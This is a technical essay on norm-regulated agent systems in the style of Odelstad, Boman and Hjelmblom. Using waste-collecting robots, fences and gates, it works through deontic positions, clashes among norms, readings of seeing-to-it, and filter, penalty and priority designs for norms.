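Only one agent acts at a time, so if the fence was up before an agent's act and is down afterwards, that agent has seen to it that the fence is not up. T2 prohibits the agent only from seeing to it that not-$d$, so the prohibited acts are exactly those that make $d$ false. If an act leaves $d$ unchanged, the agent has been passive about $d$. T3 prohibits passivity, so it prohibits every such act.

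T4 and T6 follow from the same reasoning. T5 and T7 are more lenient than that reasoning implies. For example, T5 permits an agent to keep a fence that is already up, which would be passivity by the reasoning for T3.

The table can be checked by replacing $d$ with not-$d$, which swaps "stays true" with "stays false" and "becomes true" with "becomes false". This turns the row for T2 into the row for T4 and the row for T5 into the row for T7, and leaves T1, T3 and T6 the same, as the definitions of the seven positions require.

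T5 and T7 depend only on the next state, while T2, T3, T4 and T6 also depend on the present one. Hjelmblom, in *Norm-regulated Transition System Situations*, contrasts this use of the present state with dynamic deontic logic, in which a transition's permissibility depends only on the resulting state. A designer can still ban a kind of state altogether by attaching T7 to a ground that always holds.

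Although the norms refer only to states, a designer can still use them to ban an act by name. Hjelmblom's method stores the last act as part of the state, so a norm can prohibit any next state in which the last act was, for example, "go east".

For the formal definition, let $J$ be the set of norms in the system, and let $E_i^a d$ mean that act $a$ does to $d$ one of the things marked × in the row for $T_i$. (Odelstad and Boman define six such operators, for T2 to T7, and misprint the first as $E_3$.) An act $a$ in $\mathcal{A}(\omega, s)$ belongs to $\text{Prohibited}(\omega, s)$ if there are a norm $\langle Mc, T_i d \rangle$ in $J$, with $i$ from 2 to 7, and agents $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_\nu$ such that

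$$Mc(\omega_1, \dots, \omega_\nu, \omega; \omega, s) \quad \text{and} \quad E_i^a d(\omega_1, \dots, \omega_\nu, \omega; \omega, s).$$

The permissible set is whatever remains:

$$\Delta(\omega, s) = \mathcal{A}(\omega, s) \setminus \text{Prohibited}(\omega, s).$$

One norm, applied to one choice of agents, is enough to prohibit an act. In Colour and Form, for example, Hjelmblom and Odelstad's only norm applies T7 to the condition "the two agents have identical attributes", so it prohibits any act that would make their attributes identical.

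### The waste collectors, move by move

The eight rules for the waste collectors depend only on how many squares two protected blocks share. Suppose that two collectors are $dx$ columns and $dy$ rows apart. Each block is three columns wide, so the two have $3 - |dx|$ columns in common, or none if $|dx|$ is three or more. The same goes for rows, and the number of shared squares is therefore

$$\max(0, 3 - |dx|) \times \max(0, 3 - |dy|).$$

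A move changes either $dx$ or $dy$ by one. Two collectors in the same row and two columns apart share $1 \times 3 = 3$ squares. If one of them moves closer, they share $2 \times 3 = 6$. If it moves away, they share none, and if it moves north or south, they share $1 \times 2 = 2$. Of these three results, n4 prohibits only sharing six squares.

The same calculation for every displacement gives the complete set of moves. The table applies each rule as its English wording requires:

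| Squares shared now | Distances (either way round) | Possible after one move | Prohibited | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or more in at least one direction | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 and 3, by n1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 0, 2 | none | 0 or 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | none | 0, 1, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 0 and 2 | 0, 2, 6 | 6, by n4 | 0 or 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 1 | 2, 6 | none | 2 or 6 |
| 6 | 0 and 1 | 3, 4, 9 | 3, by n6; 9, by n7 | 4 |

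A collector with several neighbours has to satisfy the table for all of them at once.

The entry for nine squares depends on how the designer defines a state. Sharing nine squares means standing on the same square, which Odelstad and Boman's definition excludes. Under it, a move onto an occupied square has no next state, so the move is not feasible and n7 has nothing to prohibit. If the designer drops the exclusion, n7 prohibits the move instead.

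Under Odelstad and Boman's definition of a state, only n1, n4 and n6 ever rule out a move, so deleting the other five rules would not change what any collector does.

The table also shows that collectors have to approach each other corner first, which is hard to see in the list of rules. Collectors with no overlap are only permitted to start overlapping by sharing one square, which means standing two columns and two rows apart. From there, the shortest permitted route to standing side by side goes through two, four and then six shared squares. Two collectors in the same row, three columns apart, could be side by side after two moves without the norms, but with them they need at least six: two to get out of line with each other, one to reach the corner, and three to close in.

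### A rule that prohibits nothing

The formal definition does not quite produce this table, because it uses only elementary norms. n1 is not elementary because its consequence is a disjunction: T4, T6 or T7 for sharing three squares, and the same for sharing two.

Suppose it is Robot 1's turn. Robot 2 is three columns east in the same row, and Robot 3 is one column west and one row north. Robot 1 shares no squares with Robot 2 and four with Robot 3.

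| Robot 1 goes | Then shares with Robot 2 | Then shares with Robot 3 | By the formal definition | By n1 as worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0 | 6 | permitted | permitted |
| south | 0 | 2 | permitted | permitted |
| east | 3 | 2 | permitted | prohibited |
| west | 0 | 6 | permitted | permitted |

For Robots 1 and 2, only the elementary norms n4 and n7 have grounds that hold. They prohibit sharing six squares and sharing nine. If Robot 1 goes east, the two robots will share three squares, so neither norm prohibits the move, and Robot 1 may make it even though n1 was written to prevent it. When n1 is not in force, two collectors in the same row, three columns apart, can be side by side after four moves instead of six.

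Under Odelstad and Boman's separate rule for disjunctions, an act is prohibited if two alternative positions both prohibit it. The rule extends naturally to three positions. Going east makes "Robots 1 and 2 share three squares" true, a result that positions T4, T6 and T7 all prohibit. Robot 1 therefore may not go east, whichever of the three positions it has.

The table of stipulations and the rule for disjunctions together determine which acts any "may not" prohibits. The only transition type that T4, T6 and T7 all prohibit is "becomes true", so a plain "may not see to it that $d$" prohibits the same acts as T4 alone, whatever the present state. T7 matches the plain "may not" only when $d$ is initially false, so T4 is the safer choice for a designer who needs an elementary norm. However, T4 is stronger than "may not" because it also permits the agent to be passive and to see to it that not-$d$,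 and these extra permissions can contradict other norms.

The rule for disjunctions fails for another kind of norm. "May not leave the matter alone" means T3, T5 or T7, and no transition type has a × in all three rows, so the norm prohibits nothing. Yet the reasoning behind T3 was that an agent who may not be passive may not leave $d$ as it was. The rule fails here because T5 and T7 are read leniently. A designer who wants to prevent passivity has to write T3.

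#### Consequences joined with "and"

Combined consequences are easier to handle when "and" joins their parts. In Hjelmblom's example of the two estates, each ground leads to three positions together, so none of the four norms is elementary. Suppose Alice owns Whiteacre, whose building is white, Bob owns Blackacre, Charlie owns nothing, and there is no fence. Hjelmblom allows four acts: doing nothing, painting Whiteacre's building white, painting it black, and putting a fence around both estates. If each norm applies only to the agent about to move, the results are:

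| Agent to move | Do nothing | Paint it white | Paint it black | Put up the fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | permitted | permitted | permitted | prohibited by T4 |
| Bob | permitted | permitted | prohibited by T6 | prohibited by T4 |
| Charlie | permitted | permitted | prohibited by T6 | prohibited by T6 |

Charlie may give Alice's white building another coat of white paint, even though he owns nothing, because the norm concerns only whether the building is white.

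Odelstad and Boman left open whether elementary norms can produce every prohibition that follows from a combined consequence. Elementary norms can do this when the consequence joins its parts with "and". For example, "T6 for the colour and T4 for the fence" implies each of its parts, so by the first closure condition the system also contains an elementary norm for each part. The norm n1 is a counterexample for consequences joined with "or", because "T4, T6 or T7" does not imply any one of the three, and no other rule on the list narrows the choice.

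The software had the same gap. In 2009, Hjelmblom and Odelstad still listed non-elementary norms among the things their program could not handle, and the single norm they gave the waste collectors was elementary.

### Clashes among the rules

The eight rules contradict each other in two places, n3 against n4 and n7, and n6 against n8, but only over results that no collector can reach in one move. Even if a collector could make such moves, they would still be prohibited. For example, a collector two columns and one row from its neighbour shares two squares with it. If collectors could jump two squares at a time, it could land directly alongside, where they would share six. Rule n3 permits this jump but n4 prohibits it, and the procedure follows n4 because nothing in the definition can make a prohibited act permissible again. A collector already alongside its neighbour could also jump clear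 of it, which n8 permits, but n6 would prohibit that jump.

This result holds for the eight rules as a written list. Odelstad and Boman's definition, however, refers to $J$, the full set of norms in a joining-system, which also contains everything that follows from the list by the closure conditions. Under that definition, the first clash results in every act being prohibited. When two collectors share one square, $J$ contains a norm from n3 with the consequence "T1, T2, T3 or T5" for sharing six squares, and another from n4 with the consequence T7. No agent can have both, so together they give a norm that leads from "the blocks share one square" to $\bot$, and $\bot$ implies every position. $J$ therefore contains norms with the consequences T5 and T7 for any state of affairs. T5 prohibits every act after which that state of affairs is false, and T7 prohibits every act after which it is true.

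In Odelstad and Boman's form, the agent to move need not be one of the agents in the ground. So as soon as any two collectors share one square, every act of every collector is prohibited and the whole team stops. This would happen the first time two collectors overlapped, because the only permitted way to begin an overlap is to share one square.

Rule n3 would have the same effect even without n4 or n7. It permits a collector to make the blocks share "any number" of squares, which Odelstad and Boman write out as every number from zero to nine. But two blocks can never share five, seven or eight squares, and Odelstad and Boman's requirements on the structure of consequences make a permission to see to something impossible equivalent to $\bot$. Limiting n3 to overlaps of zero to four squares removes both this problem and the clash.

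The clash between n6 and n8 is different because the rules concern two states of affairs, sharing at least four squares and sharing none. The contradiction follows from Kanger's postulates, but not from the requirements that Odelstad and Boman list for the structure of consequences. It stops the team only if the designer also includes in the structure the implication that produces the contradiction.

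Two prohibitions can also clash. Hjelmblom points out that the seven positions are mutually exclusive, so an agent cannot have both T4 and T7 with regard to the same fence. Someone could easily write one norm with T4, to stop a robot from putting up a fence, and another with T7, to make sure that there is none. These norms produce $\bot$ in the full system, even though they look compatible in the list, where T7 simply adds to what T4 prohibits.

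#### Reading the list or the full system

One might conclude that a program should read only the written list and apply the rules for "and" and "or" to each norm separately. That avoids the collapse, but it can miss prohibitions. Take two norms with the same ground:

- The robot may not see to it that the fence is up (T4, T6 or T7).
- The robot may not leave the matter alone (T3, T5 or T7).

The only position compatible with both norms is T7, so the robot must see to it that the fence is not up. Read separately, the first norm prohibits only putting up a fence and the second prohibits nothing, so the robot could leave a standing fence in place.

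A program could avoid both faults by combining the norms before prohibiting any act. For each state of affairs, it would collect the positions that all the applicable norms leave open, then prohibit the acts that every one of those positions prohibits. With the two fence norms, only T7 remains, so the standing fence must be removed. If no position remains, the norms contradict each other about that state of affairs, and the program can report this instead of prohibiting everything.

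Pooling would detect the clash between n3 and n4, where nothing remains for "the blocks share six squares". It would miss the clash between n6 and n8, because it treats each state of affairs separately. To detect that clash, a program would need to include the fact that blocks sharing at least four squares do not share zero.

Checking for consistency is separate from applying the norms, and Hjelmblom (2014) explicitly leaves it aside in *Instrumentalization of Norm-Regulated Transition System Situations*.

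### Permitted unless prohibited

A DALMAS permits every act that no norm prohibits, which Hjelmblom calls "negative permission". Odelstad and Boman note in a footnote that "prohibited" and "permissible" could be connected in other ways.

The default is consistent with the rule for disjunctions. An agent has exactly one of the seven positions with regard to any state of affairs. If no norm covers a fence, all seven remain possible, and no transition type has a × in all seven rows, so nothing is prohibited. In practice, an agent not covered by any norm has the same freedom as one assigned T1. However, only an express T1 can contradict a later norm.

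The opposite default, on which an agent may do only what a norm expressly permits, would demand much more of the designer. The waste collectors show how much. Suppose that a collector could make only the moves that n2, n3 or n8 permits:

| Squares shared now | Permitted now | Permitted under the opposite default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3 or 4 | 0, 1, 3 or 4 |
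| 3 | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 or 6 | none |
| 6 | 4 | none |

If the three rules were a list of everything allowed, two collectors that share two squares could move to share four, and then neither could ever move again. The only result any of the rules permits from there is sharing no squares, which is out of reach. The rules work well as a list of prohibitions with a few permissions added, but they permit far too little to be a complete list of what is allowed.

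Under the default that Odelstad and Boman chose, the express permissions have no effect. Rules n2, n3 and n8 do not change what any collector may do, as long as the program reads the written list. A designer therefore cannot create an exception by adding a permission. Suppose the designer wants to let collectors standing side by side back away, and adds the norm that a collector may always move so that the blocks share three squares. The collectors will still only sidestep, because n6 prohibits backing away until the designer rewrites it.

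If the program pools the norms, adding a permission can make a previously allowed act prohibited. Suppose that there is no fence, and that the robot may not leave the matter alone. This leaves T3, T5 and T7 open, which have no prohibition in common. Adding a permission to see to it that the fence is up excludes T7. The remaining positions, T3 and T5, both prohibit staying without a fence, so the robot is no longer free to do nothing about the fence. This result makes some sense, because the original norm was meant to stop the robot from doing nothing.

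Express permissions are still useful as a record of what the designer intended. If someone later adds a norm that prohibits collectors with no overlap from moving to share one square, pooling it with n2 leaves no position open, and the program can report the conflict. Without n2, the new norm would prohibit the only way two collectors can approach each other, and the program would not report a conflict.

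Under this default, a contradiction in the norms can prohibit too much, and Hjelmblom notes that it may leave an agent with no permissible act. That mistake is easy to notice because the agent stops. But if the designer forgets a norm, or writes one in a form the program cannot use, the agent is free to do something it should not do. Rule n1 fails in this way under the formal definition. Robot 1 goes east, the run continues, and nothing signals that the rule had no effect. A designer can catch such failures by finding, for each prohibition, a situation in which it should remove an act and checking that it does, as the table of moves does for the collectors.

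## What counts as seeing to it that something is so

Odelstad and Boman's stipulations are inconsistent about an agent who leaves a standing fence up. Under T5 the agent sees to it that the fence is up, but under T3 the agent is passive. Kanger's postulates don't settle the question, because they require that whatever an agent sees to is true, and the fence is up either way. The designer has to choose between the two views, and the choice changes which acts a position prohibits.

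### Sixteen possible prohibitions, nine usable ones

In 2013, Hjelmblom set the seven positions aside and asked what a norm about a state of affairs $d$ could prohibit. Such a norm can prohibit any combination of the four transition types, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible sets of prohibited types, from the empty set to all four.

Seven of these sets are useless as instructions. Suppose a norm prohibits both "stays true" and "becomes false" for "the fence is up". If the fence is up now, every act either keeps it up or brings it down, so the norm prohibits every act. If the fence is down now, the norm prohibits nothing. The norm gives the agent no guidance in either case, because an act can affect only whether the fence is up in the next state. Similarly, a norm that prohibits both "becomes true" and "stays false" prohibits every act if the fence is down and nothing if it is up. Hjelmblom drops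 every set that contains either pair. Four sets contain the first pair, four contain the second, and the full set contains both, so this removes $4 + 4 - 1 = 7$ sets.

The nine that remain restrict the agent in at most one way when $d$ is true and in at most one way when $d$ is false:

| | $d$ is false now: no restriction | $d$ is false now: may not make it true | $d$ is false now: may not leave it false |
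|---|---|---|---|
| **$d$ is true now: no restriction** | nothing prohibited | becomes true | stays false |
| **$d$ is true now: may not make it false** | becomes false | becomes true, becomes false | becomes false, stays false |
| **$d$ is true now: may not leave it true** | stays true | stays true, becomes true | stays true, stays false |

Odelstad and Boman's stipulations cover seven of these cells. The new ones are "stays false" alone and "stays true" alone. A norm that prohibits only "stays false" requires a robot to put up a fence where there is none, but lets it take down an existing fence.

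A designer could manage with only T5 and T7, as Odelstad and Boman define them, as long as $d$ can appear in the ground. For example, prohibiting "becomes false" has the same effect as the norm that if the fence is up now, it must be up in the next state. With the other cells, the designer doesn't have to split norms. "Leave the fence as it is" takes one norm with T6, or two with T5 and T7.

Even if the vocabulary leaves out the seven useless sets, two usable norms can together produce one of them. For example, if one norm prohibits taking a fence down and another prohibits leaving a fence standing, a robot beside a standing fence has no permissible act.

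### Making something true and leaving it true

On what we can call the *change reading*, an agent sees to it that $d$ only if its act changes $d$ from false to true. On the *result reading*, an agent sees to it that $d$ if $d$ is true after the agent acts, whether the act made $d$ true or left it true.

Suppose a farm robot must see to it that a gate is shut. It can shut the gate, open it or pass.

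| Gate now | Act | "The gate is shut" | Change reading | Result reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | shut it | becomes true | permitted | permitted |
| open | open it, or pass | stays false | prohibited | prohibited |
| shut | shut it, or pass | stays true | prohibited | permitted |
| shut | open it | becomes false | prohibited | prohibited |

On the change reading, the robot shuts the gate on its first turn and then has no permissible act. The duty prohibits every transition type except "becomes true", which is impossible once the gate is shut. A duty to see to it that the gate is *not* shut fails in the same way when the gate is already open.

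A designer who prefers the change reading can avoid this by adding "the gate is open" to the ground. The duty then lapses once the gate is shut, so the designer also needs a norm against the robot opening it again. Together, the two norms prohibit exactly what the single duty prohibits on the result reading.

Hjelmblom (2014) points out that the change reading matches each of Sergot's fifteen positions with exactly one of the sixteen sets, leaving over only the set that prohibits everything. This is a strong attraction, because the match is simple and needs no further definitions. But six of the fifteen positions, including the plain duties T5 and T7, are then matched with useless sets.

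Whether that matters depends on whom the norms are for. Hjelmblom borrows Sergot's distinction between *system norms*, which express the designer's view of which states and transitions are acceptable, and *agent-specific norms*, which regulate what one agent may do in a particular situation. The change reading is reasonable for system norms because nobody has to use them to choose an act. A designer can therefore coherently classify every transition out of some state as unacceptable.

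An agent that has to choose an act needs a norm it can comply with, so the result reading suits agent-specific norms better. In *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, Sergot (2008) also requires that individual agents be able to comply with their norms. He calls a transition "degenerately red" for an agent if every transition from the same starting state breaks the agent's norms, and he holds that no well-designed set of agent-specific norms should produce one.

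The two readings also explain why the original stipulations are inconsistent. T3 prohibits what the change reading implies, while T5 and T7 prohibit what the result reading implies.

### Leaving alone and always reversing

The result reading has its own difficulty, because it seems to leave no room for passivity, which the seven positions depend on. After any act, $d$ is either true or false, so the agent has always seen to it that $d$ or seen to it that not-$d$.

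Odelstad's doctoral dissertation of 2008 offers a way out, which Hjelmblom adopts. It describes an agent's behaviour towards $d$ by what the agent does in both cases, when $d$ is true and when it is false. This gives four behaviours:

| Behaviour | If $d$ is true now | If $d$ is false now |
|---|---|---|
| see to it that $d$ | leave it true | make it true |
| see to it that not-$d$ | make it false | leave it false |
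| *leave* $d$ | leave it true | leave it false |
| *oppose* $d$ | make it false | make it true |

The table shows that the usual definition of passivity is too broad. Odelstad's 2009 essay still abbreviates "neither sees to it that $d$ nor sees to it that not-$d$" as "Pass", but an agent that always reverses $d$ also fits that description, and it is not passive.

Chroma, from Colour and Form, would like to change colour at every turn, which means opposing "Chroma is black". It has no preferred colour, so it isn't trying to see to it that it is black or that it is white. If it changes form instead, its colour stays the same.

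We can say that a position prohibits a transition type if none of the behaviours it permits would produce that type. For example, T2 permits seeing to it that $d$ and permits passivity, but does not permit seeing to it that not-$d$. If passivity means leaving, the permitted behaviours can produce "stays true", "becomes true" and "stays false", so T2 prohibits only "becomes false". If passivity means opposing, they can produce every type except "stays false", so T2 prohibits only "stays false".

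Working through all the positions in this way gives the nine that Hjelmblom arrives at. They coincide exactly with the nine usable sets:

| Prohibited | Position on the change reading | Position with leaving and opposing |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | a form of T1 | T1 |
| becomes false | a form of T2 | T2, leaving |
| stays false | a form of T1 | T2, opposing |
| becomes true | a form of T4 | T4, leaving |
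| stays true | a form of T1 | T4, opposing |
| becomes false, stays false | a form of T2 | T5 |
| becomes true, becomes false | a form of T6 | T6, leaving |
| stays true, stays false | T3 | T6, opposing |
| stays true, becomes true | a form of T4 | T7 |

The labels differ most for duties. A norm that the fence must be up after the robot's act is a T5 norm in the last column. On the change reading it is a form of T2, in which the robot may only put up a fence or leave one standing. Two designers could therefore write different positions for the same restriction, or use one position for restrictions that differ. *Norm-Regulation of Agent Systems* develops norm operators from both the logic of positions and the types of transition.

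In the last column, T3 is equivalent to T1. It permits seeing to it that $d$ and seeing to it that not-$d$, which together can produce all four transition types, so it prohibits nothing. Under the result reading, the judge who must either send a prisoner to prison or ensure that the prisoner stays out is in the same position as someone who is entirely free. Whatever the judge does, the prisoner will be either in prison or not, and either outcome fulfils the duty. A designer can still express the judge's duty by adding "the judge has ruled" to the state and requiring T5 for it.

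The prohibition that Odelstad and Boman attached to T3 also remains, as the opposing form of T6. It is a poor substitute in the judge's case because it would make the judge release everyone already in prison.

Other combinations besides T3 also lose their effect. Four behaviours give fifteen non-empty sets of permitted behaviours, and seven of these sets prohibit nothing. One of the seven is T6 read literally, which permits both leaving and opposing but neither kind of seeing to it. T6 restricts an agent only once the designer has decided which of those two behaviours it permits.

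Describing single steps by patterns of behaviour has a drawback. An agent that leaves a standing fence alone might be keeping it up or might be indifferent to it, and we can't tell which from one transition. Hjelmblom also leaves open which logical assumptions about "Shall", "Do", "Leave" and "Oppose" would correspond to this interpretation.

### The choice in the two estates

In the example of Whiteacre and Blackacre, choosing the wrong form of passivity changes the result completely. It is again the turn of Alice, who owns only Whiteacre. Her building is white, Bob's is black and there is no fence. Her four acts have these effects:

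| Alice's act | "Whiteacre's building is white" (T1) | "Blackacre's building is white" (T6) | "A fence surrounds both estates" (T4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | stays true | stays false | stays false |
| paint her building white | stays true | stays false | stays false |
| paint her building black | becomes false | stays false | stays false |
| fence both estates | stays true | stays false | becomes true |

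Hjelmblom chooses the leaving forms of T6 and T4, because passivity here clearly means leaving things as they are. T6 then has no effect, because none of Alice's acts can change the colour of Bob's building. T4 still prohibits only fencing both estates.

If the designer chose the opposing form of T4, Alice could enclose Bob's land, because that form prohibits only leaving a fence standing and there is no fence. The opposing form of T6 would be worse, because it would require Alice to reverse the colour of Bob's building. None of her four acts does that, so all four would be prohibited. Both norms would be mistakes, even though they still read correctly as "may be passive".

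### Marking states and transitions directly

Robert Craven and Marek Sergot's *coloured transition systems* mark each state and each transition as green (acceptable) or red (unacceptable). According to Hjelmblom, their language for writing norms has separate laws for states and for actions. A DALMAS, by contrast, has only norms on acts.

With separate colours for states and transitions, a designer could mark a transition green even though it leads from a green state to a red one. Craven and Sergot originally ruled this out by requiring every green transition from a green state to end in a green state. Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, including Craven and Sergot, make this requirement optional in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (2023), though they consider it generally desirable.

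Their example of a construction contract shows why a designer might want the option. The contract specifies a result, and safety standards limit how the builder may work. Suppose the builder works safely but misses the deadline, and the designer marks that outcome as red. The original requirement then makes the transition red as well, although the builder broke no safety rule. Without that requirement, the designer can record an unacceptable result and acceptable conduct in the same step.

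A coloured system can also represent breaches, which a DALMAS excludes. Red transitions can still happen, and the designer can study what follows.

### Several agents at once

Everything so far depends on one agent acting at a time. If another agent acts in the same step, or the weather changes, one agent's act no longer determines the next state, and we can no longer tell from a change who caused it.

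Sergot illustrates this with two agents, $a$ and $b$, at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. If one lifts its end and the other does not, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks.

| | $b$ lifts | $b$ does not lift |
|---|---|---|
| **$a$ lifts** | the vase stays on the table | the vase falls |
| **$a$ does not lift** | the vase falls | the vase stays on the table |

If we applied T2 to "the vase is on the table" for both agents, both would break the norm whenever the vase fell. Neither could prevent this alone, because whether each of its acts is safe depends on what the other agent does.

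Sergot solves this by isolating each agent's share of an event, which he calls its *strand*, and giving each agent its own colouring of the transitions. These colourings must meet one condition, which he calls the "absence of moral luck". If two transitions start in the same state and $a$ does the same thing in both, then either both comply with $a$'s norms or neither does. So lifting cannot be permissible for $a$ when $b$ happens to lift and prohibited when $b$ does not.

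A rule that $a$ must not make the vase fall therefore cannot be an agent-specific norm here. The designer needs a rule about $a$'s own conduct, such as a ban on lifting. If both agents have that rule and follow it, the vase is safe, though nobody can move the table. Without such a rule, the vase can fall when neither agent has broken any norm of its own. The system norms can still mark that transition as red, and Sergot notes that this kind of mismatch between agent and system norms is common and often desirable.

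When an agent breaks a norm, the strands help show whether it could have complied. Suppose $a$ must pick up the only key on a table. If $b$ takes the key in the same step, $a$'s breach is *unavoidable*, because $a$ had no way to comply given what $b$ did. If $b$ does nothing and $a$ leaves the key, $a$'s conduct is *sub-standard*, because $a$ could have complied given what everyone else did.

Strands also allow a stricter test of who brought something about. In Sergot's logic, an agent brings about a feature of a transition if the feature is present in every transition from the same state in which the agent acts the same way, and some other transition from that state lacks it. If $a$ lifts and $b$ does not, their two acts together pass this test for the fall of the vase, but neither agent passes it alone, since a different choice by the other would have prevented the fall.

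For the farm robot, which acts alone, the test falls between the change reading and the result reading. A robot that could have opened a shut gate but leaves it shut has seen to it that the gate is shut. If the gate is locked and the robot has no key, the robot has not seen to it that the gate is shut, and it again could not meet a duty to do so.

Hjelmblom suggests using Lindahl's two-agent positions for simultaneous action in his own framework, with the environment as a possible second agent, but leaves the details for later work. The vase example shows one difficulty, because Lindahl's joint duty requires that either $a$ sees to it that $d$ or $b$ does. When both agents lift and the vase stays on the table, neither has seen to this alone by Sergot's test, so the duty would count as unfulfilled although the vase is safe. Expressing what the designer wants would require an operator for what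 the two agents see to together.

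## Representing what the agent wants

The preference structure of a DALMAS usually comes from a utility function $U_\omega$, which ranks acts by the states they lead to:

$$a \succsim_{\omega, s} b \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U_\omega(a(\omega, s)) \geq U_\omega(b(\omega, s)).$$

A ranking by numerical value is always a weak order, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive.

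Odelstad and Boman do not specify the waste collectors' utility function, except that it should depend on the waste collected per unit of time or distance. Suppose it is the number of kilos a collector has gathered so far. If the adjacent square to the east holds seven kilos, the squares to the north and south hold three each, and the square to the west is empty, the collector ranks east first, north and south equal, and west last.

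If all four squares are empty, the collector is indifferent between them, even if a large heap of waste lies two squares to the east. The ranking covers only the next state, so the designer has to include anything that matters later in that state's value. The designer could, for instance, subtract a little for every square between the collector and the nearest waste.

### What an order leaves out

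When the result of every act is certain, the choice rule needs only the preference order, so doubling all the utilities does not change the choice. But the order does not show that an agent prefers seven kilos to three more strongly than three to two, so it cannot show how much the agent loses because of a norm. Odelstad and Boman mention in a footnote that a preference structure may also contain a *difference relation*, which compares the sizes of such differences.

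Even a difference relation covers only one agent's preferences. In Colour and Form, Chroma never gets its first choice and Forma always does. To tell whether a different norm would be better for the two together, a designer needs a common scale for their gains and losses.

### When results are uncertain

Suppose a collector knows that the square to the north holds four kilos of waste, while the square to the east holds either ten kilos or nothing, with equal chances. It prefers more waste to less, so it ranks the possible results ten, four, nothing. This ranking of results does not rank the two acts, because going east may turn out better or worse than going north.

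The usual solution is *expected utility*, in which the designer multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds up the products. Both utility functions below fit the collector's order, but they lead to opposite choices:

| Utility of 10, 4 and 0 kilos | North | East | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | 4 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | east |
| 10, 6, 0 | 6 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | north |

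The utilities in the second row represent an aversion to risk. The 6 means that the collector is indifferent between four kilos for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of ten kilos and a 40% chance of nothing.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that expected utility can represent an agent's preferences between gambles if those preferences meet four conditions. They must be complete (the agent can compare any two gambles) and transitive. They must also be continuous, so that small changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference, and independent, so that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change their order.

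Uncertainty also affects the norms. In a DALMAS, a norm can prohibit an act because the act leads to some state of affairs $d$, but an uncertain act may or may not lead to $d$. Suppose a forest robot must not damage protected trees and must choose between two acts. Cutting close to a protected tree has a 10% chance of damaging it. Felling a tall tree has a 2% chance of crushing a group of ten protected trees.

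| The norm prohibits an act if | Cutting close | Felling the tall tree |
|---|---|---|
| damage is possible | prohibited | prohibited |
| damage is certain | permitted | permitted |
| the chance of damage exceeds 5% | prohibited (10%) | permitted (2%) |
| the expected number of damaged trees exceeds 0.15 | permitted (0.1) | prohibited (0.2) |

A probability threshold ignores the size of the damage, while an expectation can give a small chance of a disaster the same weight as a larger chance of a minor loss. Both also let risks accumulate when the designer applies them to one act at a time. A robot that takes a 2% risk fifty times has a $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, chance of causing damage at least once. The designer could instead set a risk limit for the whole job, but the state would then have to record how much of that limit the robot has used.

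### Filter, penalty and priority

A designer can implement a norm as a filter, a penalty or a priority. A *filter* removes prohibited acts before the agent ranks the rest, as in a DALMAS. A *penalty* lowers the utility of prohibited acts, and the agent ranks all its acts together. A *priority* ranks every compliant act above every non-compliant one and uses the agent's desires only to break ties.

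Suppose an agent has a prohibited act worth 9 and a permitted one worth 4:

| Design | Prohibited act | Permitted act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| filter | removed | 4 | permitted act |
| penalty of 3 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 4 | prohibited act |
| penalty of 6 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 4 | permitted act |
| priority | ranked second | ranked first | permitted act |

The penalty has to exceed 5 here, which is what the agent gains by breaking the norm. To match the filter in every situation, it has to exceed the most the agent could gain by breaking the norm in any of them. If all utilities lie between 0 and 10, any penalty above 10 is enough. No fixed penalty is enough if the possible gain has no limit.

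When each act's outcome is certain and at least one act complies, the filter, the priority ranking and a sufficiently large penalty all lead to the same choice. If no act complies, the filter leaves the agent no options, while the other two designs still rank the prohibited acts.

Unlike a penalty, the filter does not depend on the scale of the utilities. If the designer rewrites 9 and 4 as 90 and 40, the agent's preference order stays the same, but a penalty of 6 now leaves the prohibited act ahead by 84 to 40. Anyone who adjusts the utility function therefore has to recheck every penalty. A filter also suits norms that no gain should outweigh, such as the ban on starting a saw near a child.

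A penalty is better suited to uncertain results and to rules that people may break at a price, such as the return date of a library book. It needs no threshold, because a 1% risk of a breach lowers an act's value by 1% of the penalty. But a penalty large enough to prevent a breach that is sure to happen may still allow one that is only possible. If the act worth 9 has only a 50% chance of breaking the norm, a penalty of 6 reduces its expected value to 6, which is still more than the alternative's 4.

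The priority ranking always gives the agent an act, even when every act breaks a norm, and it needs no numbers. But it becomes extreme if the agent first ranks its acts by their risk of a breach. The agent would then reject an act with a 1% risk in favor of one with a 0.99% risk, however much more it would gain from the first. Its desires would affect its choice only when acts carry exactly the same risk, which is rare. Such a ranking violates continuity, so expected utility cannot represent it.

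### The three designs in a rescue simulation

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested agents that treat a norm in each of these ways. A simulated rescue vehicle moves on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, and entering a hazard zone breaks the norm. A user assigns the vehicle one victim, but it may meet others on the way. It can carry two victims at a time and has 45 time units to reach each one.

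The five agents differ in how they treat hazards and whether they stop for other victims. Each ran on the same 1,000 random maps, first with hazardous cells taking six time units to enter instead of one, and then with all cells taking one. These are the results without the extra time:

| Agent | Treatment of hazards | Stops for other victims? | Rescued the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| amoral | ignores them | no | 100% |
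| utilitarian | counts them as a cost in its utility | yes | 63.3% |
| deontic | prefers states outside hazard zones | no | 81.1% |
| utilitarian-deontic | rejects rescues that break the norm | yes | 50.7% |
| dutiful | same, and keeps the assigned rescue feasible | yes | 81.1% |

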